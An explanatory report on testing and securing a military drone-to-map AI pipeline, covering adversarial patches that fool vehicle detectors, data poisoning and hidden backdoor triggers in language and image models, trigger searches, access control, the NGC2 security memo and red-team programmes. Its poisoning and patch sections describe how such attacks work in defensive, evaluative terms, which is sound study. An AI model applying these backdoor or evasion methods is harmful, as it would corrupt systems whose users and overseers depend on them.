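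Kot and colleagues propose treating battlefield data as a club good, meaning that members can share it without using it up and the owner can exclude outsiders. National defence organisations would manage the club. This would suit validation, because a public manager could withhold test data from all suppliers and compare their detectors on equal terms. It would also concentrate a lot of sensitive material in one place.

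Some of that material is personal. Soldiers, prisoners and villagers appear in the footage without having agreed to its use in training software, and asking them is rarely possible. Kot and colleagues therefore want clear rules on the purpose of collection and on access, with a test of whether each use is necessary and proportionate. For a launcher detector, a manager could blur faces and delete frames without vehicles without much harm to the model. The same deletions would harm a model that must recognise civilians, the people the rules are meant to protect.

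### Language models that summarise intelligence

Suppose the intelligence cell uses a language model to write its morning summary. The night's file on the compound contains the drone's label, with a score of 0.87, the patrol's entry "civilian" and the analyst's entry "hostile". The model writes, "Launcher seen at enemy depot." Each part of that sentence has a source, but it omits the entry from the patrol, the only people who saw the vehicle from the ground.

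A summary has no single correct version, so testers have to judge each text. Human judges are slow and costly, so developers often use another model instead. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), which describes a military language model, reports using a model as the judge for all its military tests, which call for free-form answers. The judge also makes errors. If it finds no invented facts in 300 summaries but would miss one invention in five, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of summaries with an invented fact rises from about 1 to 1.2 per cent. If the judge has the same blind spots as the model it marks, the bound is meaningless. People should re-mark a sample of the summaries, including some that the judge passed.

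The results of a fixed test also become less reliable over time. *MA-Bench* (2026), which measures operational planning in language models, publishes its scenarios, marking schemes and verdicts. Outsiders can check the marking, but developers can also train later models on the answers, deliberately or by collecting them from the web. A secret test set avoids that problem, but its results still apply only to the version tested. The supplier may update the model, and the cell may change its instructions or connect another database. Each of these changes can alter the summaries.

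Serious errors may also be too rare for a small test to catch. A cell that has checked 300 summaries without finding an invented fact can't rule out an error rate of 1 per cent. At 200 summaries a day, that would mean two false ones daily, and a single false summary about a nuclear cargo would be enough to send out a boarding party.

A better test would use new files each month from recent operations, and the testers would plant traps in them. For the compound, these might be a patrol report that contradicts the drone's data, a database entry fourteen months old and a report from an informant with a poor record. Checkers would compare every claim with its source and, separately, list what the summary left out. They should run each file several times, since the same instructions can produce different texts, but count the repeats as one file when they calculate a bound.

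The U.S. Department of Defense's guidebook does not yet cover the testing of generative AI, which it leaves to future releases. According to CDAO's slides, evaluating the person and the model together is "even more vital" with such systems. The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have asked companies for software that connects to AI models and tests them continuously, including with people in the loop and when the models are under attack, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. Such software could make monthly tests cheaper, but the cell would still have to supply the files and decide which omissions matter.

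## Securing the pipeline against tampering and intrusion

A test on 300 random launchers measures how often the detector fails by accident. But if one paint pattern in a thousand hides a launcher, an enemy will look for that pattern and put it on every launcher, and a low miss rate in the test will then mean very little. The drone team's assurance case therefore has a separate sub-claim for security. To support it, the team can follow the report from the road to the planners' screen and ask who could interfere at each point.

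| Way in | What an attacker could do | Main defence | What the defence leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The scene | Put a pattern on a vehicle that makes the model miss it | Training against such patterns; a second kind of sensor | Patterns nobody has tried |
| The link | Forge, repeat or block a report | Signatures and message counters | Blocked reports |
| The store | Change the compound's database entry | Access control and an append-only log | False entries by a permitted user |
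| The training set | Add doctored or wrongly labelled pictures | Screening and provenance records | Bad pictures that look ordinary |
| The model | Swap the file, or supply a model with a hidden fault | Signed model files and searches for triggers | Faults that were there before anyone signed |
| The software around it | Exploit a flaw in an application | Code scanning and quarantine | Flaws the scanner doesn't recognise |
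| The user account | Steal a login or misuse their own | Zero trust, access by attribute, activity logs | Harm within the user's own permissions |

Signatures deal with most forgery on the link. However, an attacker could record the drone's genuine 09:14 report and send it again the next day with its signature intact. If every signed report includes a counter, headquarters can reject any report whose number it has already received. An attacker can also block reports without forging anything. The drone can send a short signed message every minute, even when it has seen nothing, so planners can tell whether the road is empty or the drone's messages aren't arriving.

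### Patterns that fool a detector

An adversarial input is designed to make a model give a wrong answer. For example, a printed sheet on a car's roof may keep an aerial detector from reporting it, even though a person looking at the image can still recognize the car.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, studied such sheets with an overhead camera that watches a side street. They trained detectors on 780 labelled pictures and tested them on another 63. The usual threshold for reporting a car is a score of 0.5. The table gives the average score for real cars, with the patches added by computer.

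| Detector | No patch | Patch designed against the original detector | Patch designed against this detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, with no training on this street | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Retrained on the street's pictures | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Retrained with the ARMOR defence | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Retraining on local pictures gave the best score on ordinary cars but almost no protection against an attacker who knew the detector. A buyer who compared only the "no patch" scores would have chosen the retrained detector over the defended one. The effect carried over to real objects. When the researchers fixed printed patches to car roofs, the retrained detector's average fell to 0.38 and the defended one's to 0.75.

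As a defence, the researchers change some of the training pictures by blacking out everything except the vehicles and putting patches of random colours on the vehicles, so the detector has to learn what a car looks like with clutter on its roof. A detector trained only on blacked-out scenes reports many false cars, so they then mix the ordinary pictures back in.

The defence is useful but partial. The strongest of several attacks that Wang and colleagues tried lowered the defended detector's score to 0.48, just under the threshold. A pipeline with the 0.8 cut-off from the first example would miss most patched cars even with the defence. With motion blur, the defended detector scored only 0.65 on cars without patches, compared with 0.95 for ordinary retraining.

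The study is also weak evidence about military vehicles. The cars were civilian, and the 63 test frames came from the same camera over the same street as the training frames. By the earlier calculation for frames from one flight, they may count as only about two independent trials. A second set of pictures, from a drone moving over a car park, gave similar results, which strengthens the evidence slightly. The researchers didn't test whether the patches work from a kilometre up, through haze, or against a thermal camera.

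For the drone team, missing a launcher is the worse error, and these patches cause misses. The team's best existing protection is its radar, because a printed patch doesn't change a radar echo much. If the radar tracks a vehicle-sized object where the drone's camera has a clear view but detects nothing, the map should show an unidentified vehicle and someone should check the image.

### Poisoned training data

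Data poisoning corrupts a model during training, months before the drone flies. A backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger, is especially hard to find. The model behaves normally on every test that doesn't contain the trigger, and testers have no reason to include one they don't know about.

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker must control a certain share of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large language model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

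Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Larger models were trained on more text, as is normal, so the largest received over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish when the phrase appeared in their input and ordinary text otherwise. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

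The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The trigger made a model answer harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

This result matters to an intelligence cell that builds its morning summaries on a commercial language model, because more training text does not dilute the poison. Anyone would notice a summary that turned into gibberish. A more dangerous backdoor would leave out a patrol's report whenever a certain phrase appeared and otherwise write fluently, but the study did not try to plant anything that subtle. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the safety training that follows, and in one experiment further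 training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic writes in its account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier studies found harder to plant.

Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This is a fair point for a company that holds its own training data, but an army that buys a finished model usually can't inspect the data, so it loses that part of the advantage.

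For pictures, the closest evidence to the drone's detector comes from the Dutch research organisation TNO. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (*AutoDetect*, 2025) collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks from online sources. They added a small coloured square to a share of the training pictures and changed the labels in those pictures to "military truck". They then put the square into every test picture and counted how often the detector wrongly reported a truck. The table shows the most successful attack at each level of tampering for one detector design, along with the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on clean pictures in the same run.

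| Share of training pictures poisoned | Attacks that succeeded | Score on clean pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not applicable | 94.9 |
| 20 per cent | 10.0 per cent | 87.9 |
| 30 per cent | 39.4 per cent | 79.9 |
| 40 per cent | 49.5 per cent | 69.1 |

The attack worked poorly. An attacker would have to corrupt about a third of the pictures, and the detector would then perform so badly on clean ones that a tester would probably reject it. The poisoned detectors also labeled clean pictures as trucks about as often as they did pictures with the square, so the square may have had little effect.

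The two studies do not show that detectors are much safer than language models. Thirty per cent of this small collection is at most about 440 pictures, the same order of magnitude as 250 documents. If the number matters more than the share for pictures too, a few hundred might also be enough in a large training set, where they would be much harder to spot. Neither study tested that, and Liezenga and colleagues say that judging the risk requires larger military datasets.

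### Screening the pictures

The Dutch team also built a screening tool using an autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. Because the team trained it only on everyday photographs, it rebuilds a road or a tank fairly well but a strange coloured square badly. The tool flags any picture containing a patch that it rebuilds unusually badly. Given one poisoned and one clean picture from the military set, it ranks the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94 per cent of the time. An army could use the tool without access to the detector or a clean military dataset.

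Most of the tool's flags would be false, because poisoned pictures are rare. If 60 of the drone team's 12,000 photographs were poisoned, and the tool caught 80 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest, it would produce 48 true flags and 597 false ones. That is acceptable here because one person, spending a minute on each, can check all 645 pictures in less than two days, and no convoy is waiting for the answer.

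Screening of this kind finds pictures that look odd. It wouldn't find an ordinary photograph of a lorry carrying pipes that a bribed contractor had labelled "launcher". A random check of 300 labels would include at least one of 60 such pictures about 78 per cent of the time, but one wrong label in 300 looks like an ordinary mistake. Provenance records help more, because the team can sort errors by contributor, retrain the detector without a suspect's pictures and see what changes.

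### Hidden triggers and models from outside

A developer who adapts another company's model may inherit anything hidden in it. A signature on the model file proves that the file is the one the supplier released, and the team should check it each time a drone loads the model. Checking the signature won't detect a backdoor that the supplier trained into the model before signing the file. The team should also insist on a file format that holds only the model's numbers, since some older formats can contain code that runs as soon as a computer opens the file.

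Some tools search a finished model for triggers by looking for a small pattern that pushes the model towards the same answer when added to many different pictures. If a tiny square makes the model label lorries, cars and empty roads as "launcher", and no similar square does so for any other label, something may be wrong with the model. The search works best for small, fixed patterns and can miss a trigger that is an ordinary object, such as a green tarpaulin with a white stripe, or a combination of things that must appear together.

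Finding a pattern that fools the drone's detector also doesn't prove that an enemy planted it, because Wang and colleagues found effective patches for detectors that nobody had poisoned. The pattern's origin matters less to the brigade than to an investigator. Either way, an enemy who knows the pattern can use it, and the team has to retrain the detector or add the pattern to the list of known weaknesses.

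### Accounts, applications and networks

Most intrusions have nothing to do with AI. An attacker who can log in as an analyst can change a vehicle's label directly, without an adversarial patch to make the model misclassify it.

Older networks tend to check people at the edge and trust whatever is inside. Under zero trust, software checks every user, device and request each time, even from inside the network. When a planner opens the compound's entry, the software checks who the planner is, whether the brigade issued the tablet, whether the tablet has its latest updates, and whether the planner may see that entry. A captured tablet would go through the same checks even inside the headquarters.

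The last of those checks usually relies on attribute-based access control, in which software compares facts about the user with facts about the data instead of keeping a list of names for every file. A rule might let somebody read a track if their clearance is high enough, their country is on the release list and their unit works in that sector. Changing a vehicle's label from "civilian" to "hostile" could require more, such as a role in the intelligence cell. The software can apply such rules automatically using the security labels that NATO specifies.

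Access rules work only if the attributes and labels they rely on are correct. An officer who moved to another brigade in March may still have the old brigade's attributes in June. If somebody labels a track too low, the software will apply its rules correctly and still show the track to people who shouldn't see it. Frequent checks can also get in soldiers' way, and soldiers who have to struggle with their security software will eventually find a way round it. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes an early version of the NGC2 tablet software that made troops type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors redesign it so that soldiers log in once while other checks run in the background.

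Access control can't stop people from misusing permissions they legitimately have. An analyst whose job is to edit the compound's entry can write anything in it. For changes that could lead to a strike, the system can require a second person to confirm. For other changes, someone has to read the activity logs and notice, for example, that one account edited 300 entries in an hour.

That work is too large for people alone. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the US Army's cyber command now uses AI agents to help operate and defend its networks. Its commander said in October that people still check all of the agents' work. The Army was also about to award contracts for agents that detect malicious activity and respond without waiting for a person. Such an agent would need the power to cut off accounts and applications, so its own account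 would be one of the most valuable to steal. If the agent acted on a false alarm, it could also cut off the planners' map in the middle of a battle.

#### Checking the software

Tablets and servers can refuse any program that lacks a valid signature from an approved supplier. This stops attackers from installing their own programs but not from compromising the supplier. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had inserted malicious code into an update of Orion, network-management software from the US company SolarWinds. The company signed the update as usual, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded it.

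Some code scanners search the source code for patterns that often lead to flaws, such as copying a message into memory without checking its length. Others compare the parts listed in the bill of materials with public lists of known flaws. Scanners raise many false alarms and mostly find familiar kinds of flaw. They can miss a rule that wrongly lets every user read every track, because the rule may contain no coding error. They also will not find a backdoor in the detector, because that fault is in the model's numerical weights.

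#### Crossing between classification levels

The drone's report may start on an unclassified network and end up on a secret one. A guard is a device or program between the two networks that passes only what its rules allow. It protects the secret network from malicious files in incoming reports, often by copying only the label, score, time and position into a new message. When data moves back to the lower network, the guard checks the security labels and blocks anything that network is not allowed to receive.

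Some networks use a data diode, hardware that physically carries data in one direction only. It gives strong protection against leaks, but headquarters can't use the same path to ask the drone unit for the photograph. A guard, like the software that checks SAPIENT messages, checks a message's form far better than its content.

### Red-team exercises

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before an enemy does. For the drone, the team might put patches on test vehicles, jam the link, ask a planner for a password by phone and try to edit the compound's entry, all in the same week. Combining these attacks matters because a system can pass each of the separate reviews described earlier and still fail when two small problems occur together.

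The US military is still learning how to secure AI against tampering and intrusion. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The programme's page, *SABER*, says that researchers usually test attacks on AI in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield. It adds that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA quotes the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, as saying that no well-developed capability exists to assess AI systems already in use on the battlefield.

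SABER is meant to build a red team that can serve as a model and test it on vehicles that the military could field within one to three years. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) names a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and a drone with ordinary and heat cameras. The attackers have to consider several sensors together. They will also receive different amounts of information about their targets, which should show how much an enemy gains from a captured drone or a leaked design. Work on patches seldom examines multiple sensors or the attacker's knowledge in the field.

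Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. Kitware (2026), which also makes two of the Pentagon's AI test toolkits, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. No results appear to be public yet, so nobody outside the programme can say whether a printed patch is a serious threat to a military drone or mostly a laboratory effect.

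Even a good red team gives limited evidence. A successful break-in reveals a real weakness, but a patient enemy with two years might succeed where the team failed in two weeks. The assurance case should therefore record how long the team had, what it knew and what it was forbidden to try.

### The memo on the NGC2 prototype

The best-documented security problem in a battlefield data platform so far was much more ordinary than adversarial patches and backdoor triggers. It involved the first prototype of NGC2, which Anduril was building under a $100 million contract, with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the US Army's information office, signed an internal memo about the prototype on 5 September 2025. Breaking Defense broke the story, and Reuters also saw the memo. BNN Bloomberg published the Reuters report as *Anduril and Palantir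 battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025).

Chiulli wrote that "we cannot control who sees what", and that the Army could neither see what users were doing nor verify that the software was secure. An adversary might gain lasting access without anybody detecting it, so the Army should treat the system as very high risk. The findings were specific:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, including classified data, whatever their clearance or need.
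- The platform kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that somebody still had to assess.

The figure of 25 is probably more worrying than the figures in the 200s, because those 25 already had a severity rating, while an unassessed finding may turn out to be harmless. Somebody still has to check the unassessed findings, and at an hour each, more than 600 would take one person at least 15 working weeks.

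On such a platform, any user could have looked up the drone's reports or the intelligence cell's notes on the compound. Without logs, the Army could not have found out whether anyone had misused them, or who.

In the Breaking Defense story *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau also quotes Chiulli, who attributed the deficiencies to what seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight or a process for it. Anduril had boasted of having a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract.

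The companies and the Army mainly objected that the memo was out of date. Anduril told Reuters that it was an outdated snapshot and that the company had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir replied that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That may well be true, because the flaws that Chiulli counted were in other companies' applications, but it doesn't address the findings about access and logs, which concerned the whole system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities. Collins (2025) reported that the Army had worked with the developer to do so. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Garciga said most problems took days or weeks to fix and one application still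 needed work.

By August 2026 the Army had a more regular process for checking applications. Officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the platform, and that scanning continues afterwards. They also said the Army has excluded vendors who couldn't meet its requirements. In one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators examined it. Army Cyber Command also assessed the platform's defences over the year.

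These accounts are encouraging, though they come from the people responsible for the platform. They address the unvetted applications most directly. They don't say how many flaws remain, or show that each user can now open only the data they need and that the platform records what they do. An assessor should ask for a demonstration in which a planner without the right clearance tries and fails to open the radar's secret track, and the attempt then appears in the log.

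### Fixing flaws later or designing them out

Anduril's defence has some merit. Prototypes are meant to reveal problems while they are still easy to fix, and the Army found these before it tried the system with a whole division, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*. A team that spent three years perfecting its security on paper might never have learned that soldiers can't type long passwords in gloves. There would be more reason to worry if the Army had published only success stories from the same period.

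The argument is strongest for flaws in a single application. If one has 25 serious errors, its maker can correct them or the Army can remove it, and nothing else has to change.

The case for adding security later is much weaker for access control and logs. To restrict data by attribute, the system needs a correct label on every record and a check in every application that opens one. Adding these later means going back through all the stored data and every application, and Axios counts more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands one of the divisions that tested NGC2, made the same point to reporters about security checks in general. If the Army built the whole complicated system first and then took it apart to scan it, he said, "It would take forever."

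Logs that were never kept can't be recreated later. If an intruder had got in while the system kept no logs and left a hidden way back, correcting the original flaw wouldn't remove them, and the Army would have no record to search. The safe course is to rebuild such a prototype from clean copies of the software, with new keys and new accounts, before anyone relies on it. The published sources don't mention whether the Army did this.

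A security failure would also do more damage as the platform concentrates data that used to be scattered. In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey describes the Army's data as "siloed in all these different places" and explains its plan to bring that data together for AI to use. Silos make planning harder, but they also limit how much data an intruder can reach with one stolen password.

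NGC2 has moved beyond the two divisions that tried it. In September 2026 the III Armored Corps became the first unit to give up an older network for NGC2 under a new fielding process (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October the Army awarded nine companies contracts worth $93.6 million to build applications for it (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Each application adds code that the Army has to check, and units that have given up their old network can't easily switch off the new one for repairs.

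The first use of real data is a sensible point to start requiring security controls. A prototype that uses invented reports on a closed network can have almost any flaw without much harm. Once it handles real data, it needs labels on the data, checks on every request, a log that users can't edit and a way to isolate a bad application. Developers can fix individual coding errors later on a schedule, starting with the serious ones. For the drone team, the detector's first trial with the brigade's live map should wait until the log works, even if the detector is ready.

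## Testing the whole pipeline, authorising it and watching it in use

By now the drone team may have a detector that passed its test, a converter that preserves the time of observation and a log that users can't edit. But the team still doesn't know how often a launcher on the road appears as a correct symbol on a planner's screen. To find out, it has to run the connected pipeline with soldiers using it.

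### Why parts that pass alone can fail together

The table follows 1,000 launchers through five stages, using illustrative success rates.

| Stage | Success rate on its own | Launchers still correctly reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The camera records the launcher at the right position | 95 per cent | 950 |
| The detector labels it | 90 per cent | 855 |
| The link and converter deliver the report intact | 95 per cent | 812 |
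| The fusion software joins it to the right track | 90 per cent | 731 |
| The screen shows it and a planner notices | 98 per cent | 716 |

No stage succeeds less than 90 per cent of the time, yet only about 72 per cent of the launchers get through.

That may be worse than the method it replaces. Analysts watching the video spotted 85 per cent of launchers, fewer than the detector. But if they phoned in each sighting over an equally reliable link to an equally alert planner, about 75 per cent of launchers would reach the map, because their reports would skip the fusion step. A test of the detector alone would have shown only its five-point lead. Fusion may still be worthwhile because it can remove false alarms.

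Multiplying the rates is correct only if the failures are independent. If several stages fail on the same launchers, such as those parked under trees, as many as 90 per cent can get through. If every stage fails on different launchers, the losses add up to 32 per cent and 68 per cent get through.

The real figure can be lower still, because a stage's test often uses better input or hardware than the pipeline provides. For example, developers may shrink a model to fit the small computer on a drone, which can make it less accurate. If the model's recall drops from 90 to 75 per cent, the figure for the whole pipeline drops to about 60 per cent. The U.S. Department of Defense's manual on operational testing therefore requires testers to run the model on the hardware and software planned for its use, or in another operational setting, and to consider how compression or conversion has affected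 it.

The same rules require testers to look for emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that come from how parts interact and that no single part was designed to produce. For example, planners might keep sending the drone back to roads where it has already found launchers. The map then fills with sightings on those roads, while other roads look safe because nobody has checked them. A convoy could then drive past a launcher on an unchecked road even though every component worked as designed.

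### Trials with ordinary users and an opponent

Integration testing connects the real parts and checks that they exchange data correctly. Operational testing has typical soldiers use the system in realistic conditions while someone tries to defeat them. American operational testers must measure how well users understand the system, how often it does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds and how much work it can handle. They must also evaluate its instructions, because a good system may fail in use if its manual is bad.

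For the drone, testers would park launchers and lorries along several roads and record where each one stood. Planners with standard training and without the developer's engineers beside them would route convoys using the pipeline on some days and analysts' phone calls on others. The same planners should use both methods in random order, because one planning team may be better than another. Meanwhile, an opposing team would jam the drone's navigation, cut the radio link for an hour and cover a launcher with planks. An observer would follow each report from the camera to the screen so the testers could tell at which stage any report was lost.

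The hard part is running enough convoys. If planners send 10 per cent of convoys past a launcher with either method, a trial of 60 convoys per method would measure the difference only to within about 11 percentage points. The pipeline could send twice as many convoys past a launcher as the analysts without the trial showing it. Measuring the difference to within 5 points would take about 280 convoys per method, more than any brigade will run.

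Simulation can supply some of the test data. Testers can replay one morning's recorded reports to twenty planning teams and get twenty sets of decisions from one set of flights. They learn a lot about the planners this way but nothing new about the camera, because all its data comes from that one morning. Simulation also lets testers explore dangerous failures safely, but they have to check it against live runs before relying on it.

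Testers can prevent some problems by joining early. The Department of Defense's *Software DT&E in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) says testers should be involved throughout development, helping to make requirements measurable and to agree on what counts as "done" in each short round of work. For example, "Nine planners in ten can state the age of a report within five seconds" is much easier to test than "Planners can see how old a report is". But a tester who has spent two years helping the developer may find it awkward to fail the result, so somebody else should run the final trial.

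### What the NGC2 trials covered

NGC2 has had more public trials recently than any comparable platform. According to GAO, the Army scheduled monthly exercises called Ivy Sting from August 2025 to March 2026, in which the 4th Infantry Division used all four layers with one software prototype. Each had its own goals. Ivy Mass, a division-scale rehearsal, followed in May 2026. The 25th Infantry Division tried the second prototype on older hardware in a separate series. Adding units gradually is a good way to build a test programme because faults are easier to trace in a small setup.

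The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is independent of the office that buys the system, wrote detailed reports on several of these events. At the Ivy Sting of January and February 2026, it found progress in AI applications, successful data exchange with other services and allies, and hardware that could support the software. It judged the transport layer resilient and effective, though the exercise had not stressed it to full capacity. The evaluators left data translation, poor links, vulnerabilities and survival against new threats for later events. The favourable findings therefore cover the easier part of the problem, since the drone's report lost its time of observation on a broken link and in a converter.

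The largest trial, Project Convergence Capstone 6, took place in July 2026 at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that about 10,000 people tried more than 90 technologies and concepts over ten days. The 4th Infantry Division fought a mock battle against a trained opposing force, and allies from Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada joined in.

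Several things went wrong, and most of them would have delayed or lost a report like the drone's.

| What happened | What it would mean for the drone's report |
| --- | --- |
| Satellite terminals overheated and carried less data | It arrives late |
| Hills and interference cut the links to drones | It never arrives, and the road looks empty |
| Drones had battery problems | Nobody is watching the road for part of the day |
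| Some soldiers lost access to parts of the platform | Headquarters has the report and the convoy doesn't |
| Monitoring tools quarantined an application | Users lose that tool until investigators finish |

The temperature was about 41 degrees just before the trial. Soldiers cooled the Starlink satellite terminals with shirts soaked in iced water, according to Spider's Web's *Starlink przegrzał się na pustyni. Ratowali internet mokrą koszulką* (2026), a Polish technology report. The terminals may not have malfunctioned, since such equipment can slow itself down to protect its electronics. Geekweek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy* relays a Wall Street Journal account that soldiers had to control flights and recover lost links on drones described as autonomous.

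Axios reported that the loss of access was temporary and came from connection problems. Other soldiers kept maps on whiteboards as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. That was a sensible precaution, but their inexperience complicates the results, since a slow decision may reflect a lack of practice rather than a fault in the software. It isn't clear from the public account whether an intruder had compromised the quarantined application. If the alarm was false, the tool removed an application during a battle, as an attacker might have done. Testers need to count such false alarms as well as the attacks that the tool catches.

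Officials stressed speed. In DVIDS's *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6*, an officer of the 4th Infantry Division said the trial let them evaluate how quickly data moves across the network and how that helps commanders coordinate. The Army doesn't appear to have published how many symbols on the map were correct, how old the underlying records were, or whether planners noticed wrong symbols. Evaluators may have collected all of this. Without it, outsiders can conclude that a division can fight with NGC2, but they can't judge how far its commanders should trust the information it shows them.

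The Army announced on 29 July, as the exercise ended, that NGC2 was "ready to scale", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called it "functional but not optimized". The Army had only just finished collecting the exercise data, so it can't have fully analysed them before deciding, although it had a year of earlier events to draw on. In October the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to expand the system, starting with I Corps, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*.

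According to Lawrence, III Armored Corps is receiving only NGC2's transport and infrastructure layers for now, while I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, is getting all four layers. Both corps will use the system in conditions that differ from the trial, so each deserves its own end-to-end test. III Armored Corps will run new radios and computers without the new data layer, and I Corps will need links across islands and long stretches of sea.

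### Who signs, and on what evidence

Authorisation usually takes more than one signature. A senior authorising official reviews the security plan, an assessor's findings and the list of unfixed flaws. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the official signs an authority to operate, often for up to three years. Separately, the programme's decision authority approves the purchase and release of the system, and a commander decides what to use it for. The security authorisation does not cover precision, so an official could properly authorise a detector that is secure against tampering but labels one lorry in three as a launcher.

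A three-year signature suits software that rarely changes. Under continuous authorisation, the official instead approves the automated process that builds, scans, tests and releases each version, then monitors its results. New versions can go out without a new signature as long as the checks keep passing. The software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's standard procedure for buying software, requires releases at least once a year and, as far as practicable, automated security testing that supports continuous authorisation, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*. The Army uses this pathway for three of NGC2's four layers.

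The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since September, requires operational testers to plan early and connect their evaluations to the automated release process. They must also accept test results from that process and data from fielded systems, provided these have been validated and are realistic enough. This saves testers from repeating work, but it also means that faulty automated tests can mislead them. If an AI model writes both a converter and the test for it, both may contain the same error, such as confusing the time of observation with the time of arrival, and the test will pass. MeriTalk reports that the instruction requires AI-generated tests to go through the same or similar review as human-written code.

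#### When an update needs a new test

A release system may not distinguish an updated map program from a retrained detector, since each is a file with a higher version number. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the software pathway treats them differently. They invented two programmes, a targeting system that fuses imagery, radar and signals intelligence, and a flight planner with no learned model. They took both through the planning documents the pathway requires and graded the guidance as explicit, partial or absent.

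The guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting system, it was explicit on testing, but only when programme staff also read supplementary material from the Pentagon's AI office. It only partly covered data, security and traceability, human oversight, and management after fielding. Lugo and Davis found no standard for detecting drift after fielding and no threshold for retraining, so staff could approve a material change to a model as an ordinary software update. The guidance also didn't clearly require a record linking each release to its data, model and settings. If the system identified a wrong target, it might therefore be impossible to tell whether the cause was a coding fault or poisoned data.

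One person did the grading, the programmes were fictional, and the study covers only planning. Its list of governing documents also omits the Pentagon's 2024 testing manual, which does tell programme managers to set criteria for new operational tests after fielding. The manual only partly fills the gap, because managers must still choose the criteria themselves.

The drone team could write its criteria down before the first release:

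| Change | Least new evidence | New approval? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The map gets a new colour scheme | Automated rerun of the old tests | No |
| The drone's maker renames a field | Replay of recorded flights through the converter | No, if every field survives |
| The developer retrains the detector | Hidden test set, with results for each subgroup, and a replay of the whole pipeline | Yes |
| The drone gets a different camera | New photographs and new flights past known vehicles | Yes |
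| The brigade moves to a forest, or winter comes | A field trial in those conditions | Yes |
| Staff want to choose targets with it | A new assurance case | Yes, from whoever may accept that risk |

The team should compare every new version with the one the official approved, because small losses can add up. If the rule lets each update lose one point of recall compared with the version before, six updates can take the detector from 90 per cent to 84, below the analysts' 85.

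### Detecting drift when nobody knows the right answer

Planners in the field rarely find out whether a label was right, so the team can't simply recalculate precision and recall each week, but it can look for indirect signs of errors.

The easiest check on a detector in use is to track the share of vehicles it labels as launchers. In the earlier test it labelled 120 vehicles in 1,000 as launchers. If the mix on the road stays the same and the vehicles are independent, a week with 1,000 vehicles should give between about 100 and 140. A count of 180 would need investigating, though the enemy may really have brought up more launchers. Software can also compare the brightness, blur and size of vehicles in the new pictures with those in the test set, and count how often reports from patrols or other sensors contradict the detector's labels.

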